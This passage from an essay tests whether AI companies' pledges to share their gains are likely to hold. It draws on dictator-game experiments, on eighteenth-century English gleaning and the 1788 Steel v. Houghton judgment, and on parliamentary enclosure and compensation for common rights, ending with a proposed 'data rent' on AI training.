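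Other findings are more favorable to promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the 2006 experiment with the experimenters unable to tell who had done what. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original, so the promisers were not just trying to look good to the researchers. Promises can also outlast the session, since in some trust experiments communication still had a large effect when people made their choices outside the laboratory, long after exchanging messages. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025) describes three experiments with 7,200 members of the public in Norway and the United States, in which even an unenforceable promise to be honest significantly reduced lying. Telling the truth is a different task from giving money away, but these experiments included far more people than most of those on sharing, and the participants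 were not only students.

### Excuses, anonymity and earned money

Dictators' generosity depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the choice, and *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) warns that results from the dictator game often do not hold when the design changes. Several of those changes make the game more like a company's situation.

An experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published in 2007 gives the dictator an excuse for taking more. She chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Taking the $6 may leave the recipient with $1 instead of $5, or it may be better for both of them. She can find out which by pressing a button, at no cost. If she doesn't, she can take the $6 and tell herself that it may have done no harm.

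*Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, analyzed 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind. Neuroscience News reports that 40% of people chose not to learn how their choice would affect the recipient, and that people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the experimenter told them. The researchers' explanation is that some people share in order to think well of themselves, and not knowing lets them still think well of themselves without sharing. A company that would rather not pay has better excuses than the participants did. It can say that it needs the money for research, or that nobody can yet measure the gains it promised to share.

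Anonymity reduces giving less than is commonly believed. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) had dictators put their gifts into envelopes in private, so that not even the experimenters knew who had given what. Two thirds gave nothing, and fewer than 6% gave half. But when Bolton and colleagues tested anonymity directly, they found no effect and attributed the difference in the earlier study to its written instructions. About half of the dictator observations in *Social preferences across different populations* come from experiments with this kind of anonymity, which made no significant difference in the main analysis.

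Hoffman's group also tested what happens when people feel that the money is theirs. They called the dictators "sellers", gave that role to the people who scored highest on a current events quiz, and told them that they had earned it. Gifts fell to a level the researchers could not clearly distinguish from that under full secrecy. In the standard game, the money is a windfall from a stranger. The founders and investors of an AI company are likely to feel that they earned theirs, so the standard game probably overstates how much they would share.

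The standard game also restricts dictators to giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) checked Engel's meta-analysis and found it robust, except that dictators give substantially less when they can also take money from the recipient. Some of the apparent generosity in the standard game may come from people avoiding the meanest available choice, whatever it is. A company may likewise have meaner choices than giving nothing, such as raising prices or lobbying for lower taxes.

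### Larger sums, repeated choices and other people's money

Nobody has run these games with sums that would matter to a company. Forsythe and colleagues found that doubling the money from $5 to $10 changed nothing, and the 2017 analysis found no significant effect of the amount. But the largest sum in that analysis's dictator games was $110, which is no basis for predicting what someone would do with a billion dollars. The 2024 experiment offers some support for the hope that growth makes sharing easier, since people gave more when they were richer or when the recipient was poorer, but the rich participants had only $3.

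The number of decisions may matter more than the sums involved. A company that has promised to share must decide every year whether to keep paying. In the 2017 analysis, dictators who played repeatedly gave about 16 percentage points less than those who played once, other things equal, although only four studies used repeated play. Over eight rounds, Vanberg's subjects also became less willing to choose Roll, even though they had a new partner each time.

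A dictator also gives up her own money, whereas a manager would mostly be giving up the shareholders'. That could make the manager more generous, because the gift costs him little personally. But his duty to the investors also gives him a respectable reason to refuse, and the research on excuses suggests that he would often use it.

The 2017 analysis left out every experiment in which subjects competed, so the averages don't reflect the effects of competition. A dictator who gives away $3 of her $10 keeps $7 and has no rival who could drive her out of business. An AI company that pays out part of its profits has less to spend on computing hardware than an equally profitable rival that pays out nothing, so even managers who want to keep a promise may not be able to afford it unless rivals do the same.

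## Gleaning in England before and after the 1788 judgment

An eighteenth-century English farmer who had brought in his wheat faced a choice much like the dictator's. He could let the poor gather the ears his reapers had dropped, or he could turn his pigs onto the field and keep everything. Unlike a dictator in a laboratory, he chose every August in front of people he had to live with, and a family's winter flour could depend on his choice. After the 1788 judgment, he also knew that the law would support him if he kept gleaners out. Gleaning still continued well into the next century, so something other than the law must have sustained it.

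### How gleaning worked

Most gleaners were women and children. A reaper with a sickle leaves many ears behind, and laborers' families came to pick them up after the last sheaf was loaded onto the wagon. *Reminiscences*, a memoir from the Blaker family of Sussex, describes them bringing food and staying from early morning until evening. At Ingatestone in Essex, according to *Ingatestone rural life in 1913* (2009), husbands and sons threshed some of the gleanings at home with flails, and later the farmers let them use the threshing machine. The local mill then ground the grain.

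Villages decided who could glean and when. In some places a church bell rang at eight in the morning to let the gleaners start and at seven in the evening to send them home. Villages also kept outsiders away. E. P. Thompson's *Customs in Common* (1991) describes how the manor court at Raunds in Northamptonshire charged John Adams and his family in 1740 with gleaning without a settlement, the legal status that made a parish responsible for someone's relief. The penalty was a shilling, and a by-law barred anyone living in Raunds on another parish's certificate from gleaning. Other villages' by-laws don't mention gleaning, apparently because everyone took it for granted.

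Farmers had obligations too, and kept their animals out of the field until the gleaners had finished. The Essex Field Club's *Fifty Years Ago in Essex* describes a farmer who didn't as "what would be called a curmudgeon".

People used the Bible to justify gleaning. Leviticus and Deuteronomy tell farmers to leave the edges of their fields unreaped and not to go back for what they have dropped or forgotten, so that the poor, widows, orphans and strangers can have it. In the Book of Ruth, a widow feeds herself and her mother-in-law by gleaning. English villagers also regarded gleaning as a customary right, a benefit that people claim because their community has long enjoyed it, whether or not a court agrees.

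Gleaning is an imperfect parallel to a company's pledge because no farmer had promised the gleaners anything. But it did give them what such a pledge offers, a share of someone else's output.

### What it was worth to a family

Peter King's *Customary rights and women's earnings* (1991) examined how much gleaning mattered to poor rural households between 1750 and 1850. Gleaned grain sometimes accounted for more than 10% of a laboring family's annual income, according to his *Gleaners, farmers and the failure of legal sanctions in England 1750–1850* (1989, reprinted 2006). Other historians' figures range from about 5% to 12.5%.

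As a rough illustration of such percentages, suppose a family gleaned six bushels of wheat. At five shillings a bushel, about the average price in the year to July 1785, the wheat would be worth 30 shillings. That would be 6% of a household income of £25 a year, or 10% of an income of £15.

These figures are uncertain. "Sometimes more than a tenth" describes the better cases, not the average. Families ate what they gleaned, so no employer's wage book recorded it, and the amount depended on the weather, the crop and how many children a family could send into the field. Remembered amounts may also be too high, since the older women of Ingatestone were proud of how many bushels they had brought home.

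An annual percentage also does not show who earned the grain or when. In East Anglia, the corn-growing region King concentrates on, women were losing their income from spinning, and farmers were offering them less paid work. Gleaning was one of the few ways a woman could still protect her household against the winter, so women came to depend on it more while employers had less use for their labor.

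### Two lawsuits from one village

Until the 1780s no court had clearly ruled on whether the poor had a legal right to glean. The Court of King's Bench came closest in 1766, in a case about people jailed in Berkshire for gleaning in a barley field that the reapers had only partly cut. Lord Mansfield said that nobody could justify stealing by calling it gleaning, but another judge remarked that the right to glean appeared in the law books.

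The test case came from Timworth, a Suffolk village of about 150 people. King reconstructs its history in *Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in Late Eighteenth-Century England* (1992). John Worlledge, the village's biggest farmer, sued a shoemaker named Benjamin Manning for trespass, and the case reached the Court of Common Pleas in 1786. Manning's side argued that poor people in general had a right to glean, not only those of the parish. Manning lost, but because the claim was so broad, the ruling did not settle whether the poor could glean in their own parish.

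The second case did settle it. Mary Houghton, the wife of another shoemaker, had gleaned barley on land that James Steel farmed. The law then did not let Steel sue a married woman without her husband, so he sued them both. The Court of Common Pleas heard the case as *Steel against Houghton et Uxor* ("et uxor" is Latin for "and wife"). Some modern accounts wrongly place both cases in the House of Lords.

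The Houghtons did not deny that Mary had gone into the field. They pleaded that Steel had already carried off his crop, that they were poor, and that Timworth was their legal parish. Steel answered with a demurrer, meaning he accepted those facts for the sake of argument but said they were no defense. That left the judges with only a question of law, which they heard argued twice in 1787. In June 1788 they found for Steel by three to one.

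### Charity or right

Lord Loughborough, the chief justice, held that property meant exclusive enjoyment, so a stranger could not have a right to come in and take things. He also thought that a right at common law had to be the same across the kingdom, whereas some districts had no gleaning and others had their own versions. In his view, helping the poor was a religious duty and not a legal one. In ancient times the poor had received a third of the tithes, the tax that supported the church, but he said even this was "a matter of charity rather than of right".

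He also argued that a right to glean would cut the farmer's profits and so reduce what he could pay in local taxes for poor relief. The poor would gain in the autumn and "be liable to starve in the spring". This argument is weak, because much of the grain would otherwise have gone to the farmer's pigs and sheep or rotted where it fell. It cannot have been worth nearly as much to him as to a family that made bread from it.

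Mr Justice Heath was blunter. He predicted that laborers would scatter corn on purpose for their wives and children to find, and that a right to glean would "raise the insolence of the poor". He saw no need for one, since the law had already pledged all the landed property in the kingdom to poor relief, which he called "a nobler fund". (Parliament restricted that fund severely in 1834.)

The third judge in the majority, Mr Justice Wilson, had the best legal point. A right needs definite owners and a definite subject, and he found neither. The poor of a parish were a changing group, and the amount of corn on the ground depended "entirely on [the farmer's] pleasure". Wilson added that "the soil is his, the seed is his", so in natural justice the profits were his too. Thompson objects that this account leaves out the labor of the people who reaped the field. Wilson was appealing to the same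 feeling of having earned the money that made dictators in laboratory games give less.

Henry Gould dissented, arguing that differences between districts did not disprove a general right to glean any more than local rules of inheritance disproved the common law. In Kent, for example, sons traditionally divided their father's land equally, while in most of England the eldest took all of it, and lawyers treated the Kentish rule as an exception. This answers Loughborough's demand for uniformity well, but it is a weaker answer to Wilson's complaint that nobody could say exactly who held the right or how much it entitled them to.

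The Houghtons might have claimed a local custom of Timworth instead of a right that covered all England. Thompson suggests that their lawyers avoided this because of Gateward's Case, in which judges had decided in 1607 that the "inhabitants" of a place were too vague a group to hold such a right in another person's land. But gleaning practice varied too much to support a national right either. Anyone who sued on a promise to benefit "everyone" would face much the same objection as in Gateward's Case, that the group is too vague, unless the promise took the form of a charity.

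### Who wanted the case and why

In the late eighteenth century Worlledge paid about a third of Timworth's poor rates, the local tax for poor relief, and Steel paid about a twelfth, so neither plaintiff was a struggling farmer. Worlledge also served every third year as overseer of the poor, the unpaid official who handled the relief money, which regularly gave him some say over what the village's poorest families received.

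The *Bury and Norwich Post*, which covered the case at length, reported that Steel had sued not to exclude the poor altogether but "to prevent their gleaning barley and other soft corn". King shows why barley might have mattered. It took up more than 42% of the sown land in that sandy part of Suffolk, compared with 12% for wheat. Farmers there made much of their living from sheep and often sowed grass or clover under the barley for later grazing. Barley also had to dry in the field for longer than wheat, which made it easier to steal. At nearby Eriswell, neither the farmer nor the gleaners could rake the stubble, because what was left was for the sheep.

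The harvest of 1785 made this competition worse. William Godwin, a Suffolk farmer, recorded seven weeks of heavy storms, which washed whole fields of turnips, the sheep's winter feed, out of the ground. The harvest was also late, so the gleaners probably had less time between the removal of the crop and the arrival of the flocks.

Fear of crime may have played a part too. Prosecutions for property offenses at the Suffolk assizes, the county's higher criminal court, rose from an average of 16 a year in 1777–82 to 33 in 1783–85. But there is little sign of a crime wave in Timworth. The lower court at Bury tried practically no one from the area in the later 1780s except Worlledge himself. Poor rates were not at a peak either. They averaged £58 a year in 1785–88, nearly three times the level before 1775 but well below the £80 of 1777–78.

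Lord Cornwallis owned almost all of Timworth and wanted to enclose its open fields. The Houghtons, who owned one of the few pieces of land that he did not, had to mortgage their property and then sell it, and the estate completed the enclosure in 1796. But there is little evidence that Cornwallis used the lawsuit to ruin them. He left for India just before the court ruled on the first case, and neither his letters with his brother nor his lawyer's accounts mention gleaning. King thinks the richer tenant farmers were probably the main people behind the lawsuit, though he does not assume that their main motive was to control gleaning.

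The Houghtons had to pay Steel's legal costs of £35 as well as their own two barristers. They could hardly have fought the case without help, some of which probably came from Capel Lofft, a local landowner and magistrate with legal training who wrote in defense of the gleaners but later distanced himself from them. Few people who needed to glean could have afforded to test in court whether they had the right. Mary Houghton last appears in the records as a widow living on about £6 a year of poor relief, so Steel's costs alone were nearly six years of her later income.

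### Why gleaning went on

Handbooks, including some written for farmers, cited the judgment from 1792 into the twentieth century, and by 1904 it was known in the law reports as "the great case of gleaning". It made much less difference in the fields. A few years after the ruling, the traveler Samuel Pratt described hundred-acre fields covered with gleaners within a few miles of Timworth. King, in *Crime and Law in England, 1750-1840*, treats the episode as a failure by the central courts to criminalize one of the poor's most valuable customary rights.

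Part of the explanation is that the judgment gave farmers the right to sue gleaners but did not ban gleaning. Suing a family with no property would cost a farmer more than he could hope to recover, and the Houghtons were unusual in owning property. The court also ruled only on the common law, so villages could keep regulating gleaning under their own by-laws. King found at least one parish where the authorities tried to control gleaning after 1788, but he calls it exceptional.

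Farmers who wanted to stop the gleaners had to do it themselves, and King describes the gleaners acting together to defend what they considered their rights. Women in particular refused to give way to threats or lawsuits, and gleaners sometimes brought assault charges against farmers. Farmers could not count on the local magistrate to take their side, since he might be someone like Lofft. Public opinion was also divided. In June 1786, shortly after Manning lost, the *Bury and Norwich Post* quoted James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*, which urges farmers to fling the gleaners a "liberal handful" from the full sheaf.

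Farmers also needed workers. Thompson argues that hardheaded farmers had good reason to tolerate small customary benefits, because these helped to keep people in the village and available for haymaking and harvest. Gleaning took place at the time of year when a quarrel could do a farmer the most harm. The woman he turned out of one field might be the wife of a man he was relying on to reap the next. She had little labor of her own to withhold, because there was little paid work for women, but others in her household could withhold theirs.

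A difficulty with this argument is that agricultural writers at the time used the shortage of labor to argue against gleaning. They complained that women who could glean for themselves would not work for wages at harvest. A farmer who believed this would have wanted less gleaning when workers were scarce. Farmers who needed labor therefore had a reason to keep the village contented, but not necessarily by allowing gleaning.

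*Harvest Technology*, an article on nineteenth-century Lincolnshire, shows that the strength of gleaning varied among farmers under the same law. The custom was strong in the lowlands, where people had grown corn for centuries and most farmers were small, many of them perhaps with relatives among the poor. It was weak on the uplands, where large farmers had begun growing cereals on a big scale only in the later eighteenth century. When the upland farmers considered switching from the sickle to the scythe, most of them saw "loss of gleaning to the poor" as "no valid objection". Family ties and tradition thus seem to have mattered, but upland farmers also had more to gain from the scythe, because it saved them more labor and more grain on a large acreage.

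In the repeated game, the judgment removed what little legal penalty a farmer might have faced for shutting out the gleaners. He still had to consider his need for workers, his reputation and the trouble the gleaners could cause. He lost little by letting them in, so these considerations were usually enough to make him do so. The newspaper reported that the men who won the case had never wanted to end the gleaning of wheat. That report may have been an attempt to calm the neighborhood, but if it was accurate, the survival of wheat gleaning is weaker evidence of the gleaners' strength than it first appears.

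Thompson notes that the judgment helped farmers who wanted to reserve gleaning for their own laborers' families, especially after enclosure had moved the harvest from open fields into private ones with hedges and gates. Such a farmer could let his reapers' wives glean but exclude a widow with no working man in her household, even though the Bible names widows among those for whom gleanings should be left.

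### Why it declined

The amount of corn left on the ground after harvest began to fall long before there was a successful reaping machine. A scythe cuts lower than a sickle, and the shorter stubble let Lincolnshire farmers rake up loose corn and recover sheaves that fell off the wagon. Farmers who used scythes also tended to cut earlier, before the ripe grain could shake loose. High prices during the wars with France gave them a strong reason to save as much grain as they could. Gleaners knew that scythes left them less corn and preferred fields cut with sickles.

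Machines took this much further. *Memories of an Essex Farm Worker from the 1840s* ("Joseph", 1900) contrasts the sickles of about 1840 with the binder of 1900, which cut the corn close to the ground and tied it into sheaves. The Sussex memoir likewise says that the machine left very few ears behind. By 1913 practically nobody in Ingatestone gleaned any more, and the account from that year attributes this mainly to the machine. These writers were all looking back on a village life that had gone, sometimes with open regret, but they agree about the machine's effect and had no obvious reason to invent it.

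Other changes came in the same decades. Imports of cheap grain brought the price of wheat down by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and English farmers grew much less of it. Laborers' wages bought more bread than their grandparents' had, which made a day of gleaning less worthwhile. From 1880 the law required children to attend school until they were at least ten. Schooling alone probably mattered less than one might expect, because schools could close for the harvest. The one in the Sussex memoir always did, so that the children could help. The Ingatestone writer suggests that perhaps children had simply become less industrious or less obedient.

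Machines, cheap bread, better wages and schools all arrived within about thirty years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The most useful comparison would be between villages with the same bread prices and schools that bought binders at different times. Lincolnshire farmers adopted the scythe decades before cheap imports or compulsory schooling, and the evidence from there shows that better harvesting could reduce the gleaners' share without any of the other changes.

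The binder makes it hard to draw any lesson about bargaining power, because it reduced the farmers' need for harvest workers and the supply of gleanings at the same time. If farmers had begun turning gleaners away once they needed fewer reapers, that would closely fit the theory of the commitment problem. There is no sign of this at Ingatestone, where the farmers had even been threshing the gleanings for the families who gathered them. But the farmers gave up almost nothing by letting families gather the little that was left, so their tolerance is poor evidence of what they would have done if the gleanings had still been worth keeping. They also still needed some workers to drive the binder, stand up the sheaves and cart them home.

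Winning the case in 1788 would not have protected the gleaners from any of this. The Houghtons claimed only what remained after the farmer had finished, and as Wilson pointed out, the farmer decided how much that was. A later farmer with a binder could have fully respected this right and still left almost nothing on the ground. To keep their share of the harvest, the gleaners would have needed a claim to a definite quantity of grain, which nobody in the case had asked for.

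## Enclosure: who was compensated for lost rights and who was not

Some of the gleaners' contemporaries had a claim to a definite quantity. At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, 53 houses carried the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep on other people's land. This was a common right, a legally recognized right to use someone else's land, usually attached to a house or holding. Enclosure turned shared land into separate private holdings and ended the common rights over it. When land was enclosed by Act of Parliament, the owners of those rights received land in exchange. People who had used the same land without a legal right generally received nothing.

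According to Shaw-Taylor's *Who had access to common land?* (2025), villagers with common rights grazed animals on the common or waste, which was rough pasture, heath or fen. In some places they could also dig peat or cut gorse there for fuel. Their animals grazed the arable fields after the harvest and the meadows after haymaking, although individuals owned the crops. A family had common rights if it held strips in the fields or lived in a house that carried them, but many families did neither.

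### From petition to fence

Without an Act of Parliament, a whole parish could be enclosed only if every landowner agreed, though owners often fenced parts of it piecemeal. An Act let the larger owners overrule the rest. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, count 5,383 such Acts.

Hammond and Hammond (1912), in *The Village Labourer, 1760-1832*, reconstructed the enclosure procedure from Parliament's records. They were fierce critics of the landowners, but the records they printed are useful regardless of their politics. A single large landowner could start the process by signing a petition. From 1774 the promoters also had to post a notice on the church door on three Sundays in August or September, though they had usually agreed on the plan among themselves by then. A member of Parliament introduced a bill, which the promoters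 had often already drafted, and the House of Commons sent it to a committee drawn mostly from the members for that county and its neighbors. A Commons inquiry found in 1825 that the committee members had generally been those "most interested in the result".

The committee reported whether the landowners consented. It weighed their consent by how much property they held, and usually looked for three quarters or four fifths in favor. The Hammonds imagine a squire with 800 acres of private, fenced land in a parish where a hundred cottagers and small farmers have 200 acres of open field between them. He holds four fifths of the property, so he decides. Tenants of houses with common rights had no say, and neither did squatters, who had built on the common without clear title. Opponents could petition Parliament, but they needed lawyers in London. When some owners on Holy Island objected in 1791,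 the Commons agreed to hear them, but then voted 47 to 12 against it while their lawyer was waiting.

The Act named commissioners, usually three, who had the land surveyed and invited claims. At Ashelworth in Gloucestershire, which Parliament enclosed in 1797, claimants had to submit written claims by the commissioners' second meeting. Anyone whose claim the commissioners rejected had three months to go to court. The commissioners then made their award, a document that laid out new roads and gave each successful claimant a compact plot, called an allotment, in place of scattered strips and common rights.

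The owners had to share the cost of the lawyers, the survey, the commissioners and the roads, and most also had to fence their new plots. Heldring and colleagues cite an average cost of at least £12 an acre over the whole period. For a farmer with 20 acres, that came to £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year in the late eighteenth century.

Small plots also cost more per acre to fence. A square one-acre plot has a boundary of about 835 feet, while a square hundred-acre plot has one of about 8,350 feet, a tenth as much per acre. Some owners paid nothing for fencing. At Ashelworth, the other proprietors had to fence the land that went to the tithe owners.

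Heldring and colleagues report that historians now find little corruption in the enclosure process. The commissioners seem to have been almost excessively careful about the law. If so, the poor did badly mainly because of which claims the law recognized.

### Why long use was not enough

The most important rule came from Gateward's Case in 1607, which held that the "inhabitants" of a place were too vague a group to hold a common right. According to Loux (1993), in *Persistence of the Ancient Regime*, the judges thought such a right too uncertain for the law because each person would have it only while living there. They also objected that landowners could not end it in the usual way, by getting the holder to give it up, because the next inhabitant would have it again. Loux believes the judges mainly wanted landowners to be able to enclose.

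After 1607, only copyholders (tenants whose title appeared in the manor court's records) could claim common rights by custom. Other villagers might have gathered fuel on the same heath for generations, but long use gave them no legal right to do so.

The rule applied only to taking things from the land, so inhabitants could still have a customary right to go onto it for other purposes. In 1904 the fishermen of Walmer won the right in court to keep drying their nets on a strip of private ground, and the owner had to give up his plan to build there. But nineteenth-century judges rejected inhabitants' claims to a custom of taking beach sand to manure their fields or lopping branches from trees. Loux uses cases like the fishermen's to dispute E. P. Thompson's view that the common law had destroyed custom as a source of rights in the eighteenth century. She accepts, though, that landless people's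 claims to take produce continued to fail. These included claims to fuel and grazing, which poor households most needed from the common.

When Parliament extinguished the common right attached to a rented house, the allotment normally went to the landlord, who owned the right along with the house. A laborer who rented the house and kept a cow on the common lost the pasture and could only hope for a lower rent.

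Parliament was free to be more generous than the courts. A judge could not give a right to a group as loosely defined as "the inhabitants", but an Act could list the houses whose occupiers would benefit, as the Act for Cheshunt in Hertfordshire did.

### Cheshunt, 1799 to 1813

Cheshunt had about 1,555 acres of common fields and meadows and a common of about 1,186 acres. In February 1799 the lord of the manor, the main tithe owner and several others petitioned to enclose them. Some of the other owners objected in May. They said that many people in small houses supported their families by using the common, which lay at the far edge of the parish, and that hired herdsmen made this possible by looking after everyone's animals together. They argued that enclosure would leave the smaller commoners with plots too small and too far from home to be of much use.

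The committee heard the objectors' lawyer and approved the bill. Of the 6,930 acres counted, the owners of 314 had refused consent and the owners of another 409 were neutral, so the owners of about 90% of the property were in favor. But only 2,741 acres were to be divided. More than 4,000 of the acres that counted toward their owners' weight were therefore land that enclosure would not affect.

Of the three commissioners, one represented the lord of the manor, one the tithe owner and one everybody else. They took more than six years. Their award, enrolled in February 1806, divided about 2,668 acres:

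| Recipient | Acres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tithe owners | 474 | 18% |
| Lord of the manor and the trustees of his predecessor | 438 | 16% |
| Anne Shaw, who held two smaller manors | 377 | 14% |
| Oliver Cromwell, a local landowner | 108 | 4% |
| Occupiers of cottages, jointly | 100 | 4% |
| 213 other owners, plus roads and gravel pits | about 1,171 | 44% |

Only 23 of the 213 received more than ten acres. Another 141 received between one acre and ten, and 49 received less than one. At £12 an acre, a five-acre plot would have cost its owner £60, and probably more because small plots need more fencing per acre. The commissioners had honored these people's claims, but some of them may have found that selling the land was their best option.

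The hundred acres for cottagers were unusually generous. They were for people who occupied a house with common rights, a rent of no more than £6 a year and a garden of at most a quarter of an acre, so tenants qualified as well as owners. The other owners paid for the fence. Each household could graze a horse, two cows or seven sheep there for free from May to the start of February.

The arrangement did not work, and by 1813 the trustees of the land, who included the lord of the manor and the vicar, were asking Parliament to change it. According to the new Act, the cottagers "derive little if any Advantage" from the hundred acres because most lived too far away, most could not afford to keep animals, and other people's cattle were eating the grass. Parliament let the trustees lease the land at the best rent they could get and divide the money among the households. The trustees could also borrow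 up to £500 for expenses, to be repaid at £50 a year with 5% interest. If they borrowed the full amount, the first £75 of rent in the first year would go to the lender.

Unlike the gleaners, these cottagers had a statute, a definite area and trustees responsible for it. Their claim still brought them almost nothing for seven years, because a right to graze is worth very little to someone without a cow. Money did not have this drawback. An AI company that promised everyone access to its systems, rather than income, could keep its promise in full and still leave many people no better off if they lacked the equipment, customers or capital to benefit from it.

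### How much laborers had to lose

The Hammonds believed that most village laborers had land or common rights before enclosure, and that enclosure drove great numbers of contented people into permanent poverty. Later historians who share their sympathies have been more careful about what the poor had. Jane Humphries argued in 1990 that women and children did most of the work of using the commons, so losing the commons made families more dependent on wages and women more dependent on the men who earned them. Jeanette Neeson's *Commoners* (1993), mainly about Northamptonshire, argues that common rights sustained a real peasantry of small landholders, cottagers and laborers until Parliament enclosed their villages.

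*The Labourer and the Land*, a thesis chapter on Worcestershire, reviews evidence of what commoners lost and how they resisted. Neeson found that even laborers without animals gathered fuel, nuts and berries on the commons, and that their children earned money there by minding sheep and pigs. She also found much more resistance than records of opposition in Parliament show. At Walgrave in Northamptonshire, people were still stealing wood from the hedges and throwing down walls decades later, because feeling against enclosure was "very bitter". In 1789 John Byng, a traveler, met an old woman in Derbyshire who had lost a cottage with a garden and beehives, her share of a flock of sheep, food for her geese and her supply of fuel. She had paid 50 shillings a year for the cottage, while her new one cost £9 10s, almost four times as much, and had no ground.

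Shaw-Taylor tested the claim about rights by finding out who held them. For Weston Turville, he matched the houses that carried common rights to their owners and tenants, and then looked up those people's occupations. Laborers made up 64% of the village's men, but they owned only 2–3% of the houses with common rights and made up 13–18% of the tenants. Farmers held 69% of the tenancies, and some had as many as five of the houses. He found similar results in other villages and concludes that 85% of agricultural laborers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century. In his earlier *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), which covers ten settlements in the south and east Midlands, he argues that most laborers never had common rights, so the loss of those rights through enclosure cannot have made them dependent on wages.

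The poor may have had little common land to use. In *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, Clark and Clark (2001) treated land belonging to charities as a sample of all land and estimated that 27% of land was common in 1600. Most of this was stinted, meaning that only people with a formal right could graze animals on it, and each right covered a fixed number. Only 4% of land was waste that the landless poor could use, and most of that waste was poor in quality.

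I find the evidence against the Hammonds' picture convincing as far as cows are concerned.

Shaw-Taylor says that villagers without common rights lost nothing at enclosure, but this leaves out people who had gathered fuel or kept a few geese on the waste because nobody stopped them. A register of houses and men's occupations would not record a woman collecting gorse. She lost much less than a family with two cows did, and no commissioner had to put a value on her loss.

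Thompson thinks farmers had let such people use the common partly to keep harvest workers nearby, as with gleaning, and partly because a family with some food of its own cost less in poor relief. Because the poor had used the common only with the farmers' tolerance, they had no proof of a right to show the commissioners.

### Bigger harvests and more unequal land

Enclosure might at least have produced enough extra grain to make everyone better off, but this is hard to measure because landowners chose whether to petition for an Act. Those who had already fenced most of a parish had less to gain from an Act and probably already had good yields. A simple comparison of parishes with and without Acts could therefore make enclosure look less productive than it was.

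Heldring and colleagues got around this by using differences between parliamentary committees. Bills often failed because they broke a detail of Parliament's procedural rules, and the local members who sat on the committees probably applied those rules in much the same way to every parish in their area. For each parish, the researchers calculated the success rate of petitions from other nearby parishes that would have faced similar committees. They used this rate to predict whether the parish would enclose by Act, then estimated how yields differed with the predicted chance of enclosure. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, isolates the effect of enclosure only if the committees' habits affected harvests solely through enclosure. Nobody can prove this, but the success rate was unrelated to several characteristics that would have made enclosure more profitable.

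The farming data covered about 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed by Act. By around 1830, enclosure had raised wheat yields by an estimated 45%. It had also raised the Gini coefficient for land value, which averaged 0.74, by 22 percentage points.

The 45% estimate applies to parishes where the committee's decision could have determined whether enclosure happened. For the average parish, including those with little left to enclose, the researchers' estimate is 75–78% lower, or about 10–11%. They also found that rents on the same plots of charity land rose by about 25% after enclosure. Robert Allen, using older methods, had found wheat yields only 1.9% higher in enclosed parishes. Enclosure probably raised output, but the size of the increase is still uncertain.

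The rise in inequality is consistent with the costs of enclosure, since owners who could not borrow might have had to sell. Earlier research cited in a Cato Institute (2023) brief on the study found that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open. A Gini coefficient for land does not measure what happened to laborers who had no land before or after enclosure, so it cannot settle the dispute about their losses.

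The argument that growth makes sharing cheap seems to hold for many parishes even on the lower estimate. The poor's use of the waste was probably worth little compared with a tenth more wheat, so landowners there could have paid for it out of the gains. Some did provide for cottagers, as at Cheshunt, but compensation usually depended on legal title, not on need or what the owners could afford.

Legal title may have protected small owners as well as it did because members of Parliament held their own land by title. If they had ignored a cottager's deeds, they would have weakened the principle that protected their own estates. They had no such reason to protect a custom of gathering gorse. On this reading, ordinary people's claims on AI companies would be safest in a form that powerful people also rely on, such as shares.

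### AI as a new enclosure

Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, argues that AI companies are now doing something similar to what the landowners did. She asks what would follow if the companies' claims about future AI capabilities were true, without vouching for those claims. The commons in her argument is "economically relevant intellectual capacity", meaning people's ability to use their minds and earn a living from it. Just as enclosure separated laborers from the land, automation would separate workers from the value of their thinking. The companies would do this without asking or paying the workers, using data the workers had produced.

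Her remedy comes from Thomas Paine, the English-born revolutionary, who published *Agrarian Justice* in 1797, while Parliament was passing enclosure acts. Paine held that the earth was originally everyone's common property, and that farmers were entitled to the value they added by cultivating land but not to the land itself. He concluded that each landowner owed everyone else a ground rent. He proposed to collect this rent through a 10% tax on inherited property and put it into a National Fund. The fund would pay everyone a single sum at 21 and a yearly sum from the age of 50, payments he regarded as justice rather than charity.

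Paine's scheme avoids the difficulty in Gateward's Case, that nobody could say who held the right or who could give it up. Under his plan, everyone of a certain age holds the right, the amount is fixed, and nobody has to prove that an ancestor kept animals on the common. But only a legislature could create such a right, and Parliament did not do so.

Vipra's version is a "data rent", a tax on each gigabyte of data that a company uses to train a model, to pay for a basic income. She chooses data because almost everyone contributes to it and because training is a convenient point to collect the tax. She acknowledges that data is only a stand-in for intellectual capacity, that the rate would have to be a political choice, and that she cannot say whether the proceeds would support an adequate income. She also leaves open how the scheme would work across borders. A company could lower its bill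 by learning to train on less data, much as a farmer with a binder left less grain for the gleaners.

Her history is less reliable than her proposal. She writes that every family had rights over a piece of land before enclosure, but Shaw-Taylor's figures contradict this. She also describes enclosure as theft without compensation, but owners like those at Cheshunt were compensated. These errors don't affect Paine's argument, which bases a person's claim on having been born rather than on having used a common.

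The corrected history may suit Vipra's comparison better. Copyright holders are like the villagers with title. They can sue, and Vipra notes that OpenAI had already signed licensing deals with the Associated Press and Shutterstock. She warns that companies may be able to pay off such owners and carry on. An office worker whose job disappears has no comparable property right in it, however long she has held it. In their 2023 contract, Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI, but they did so by striking while the studios still needed scripts.

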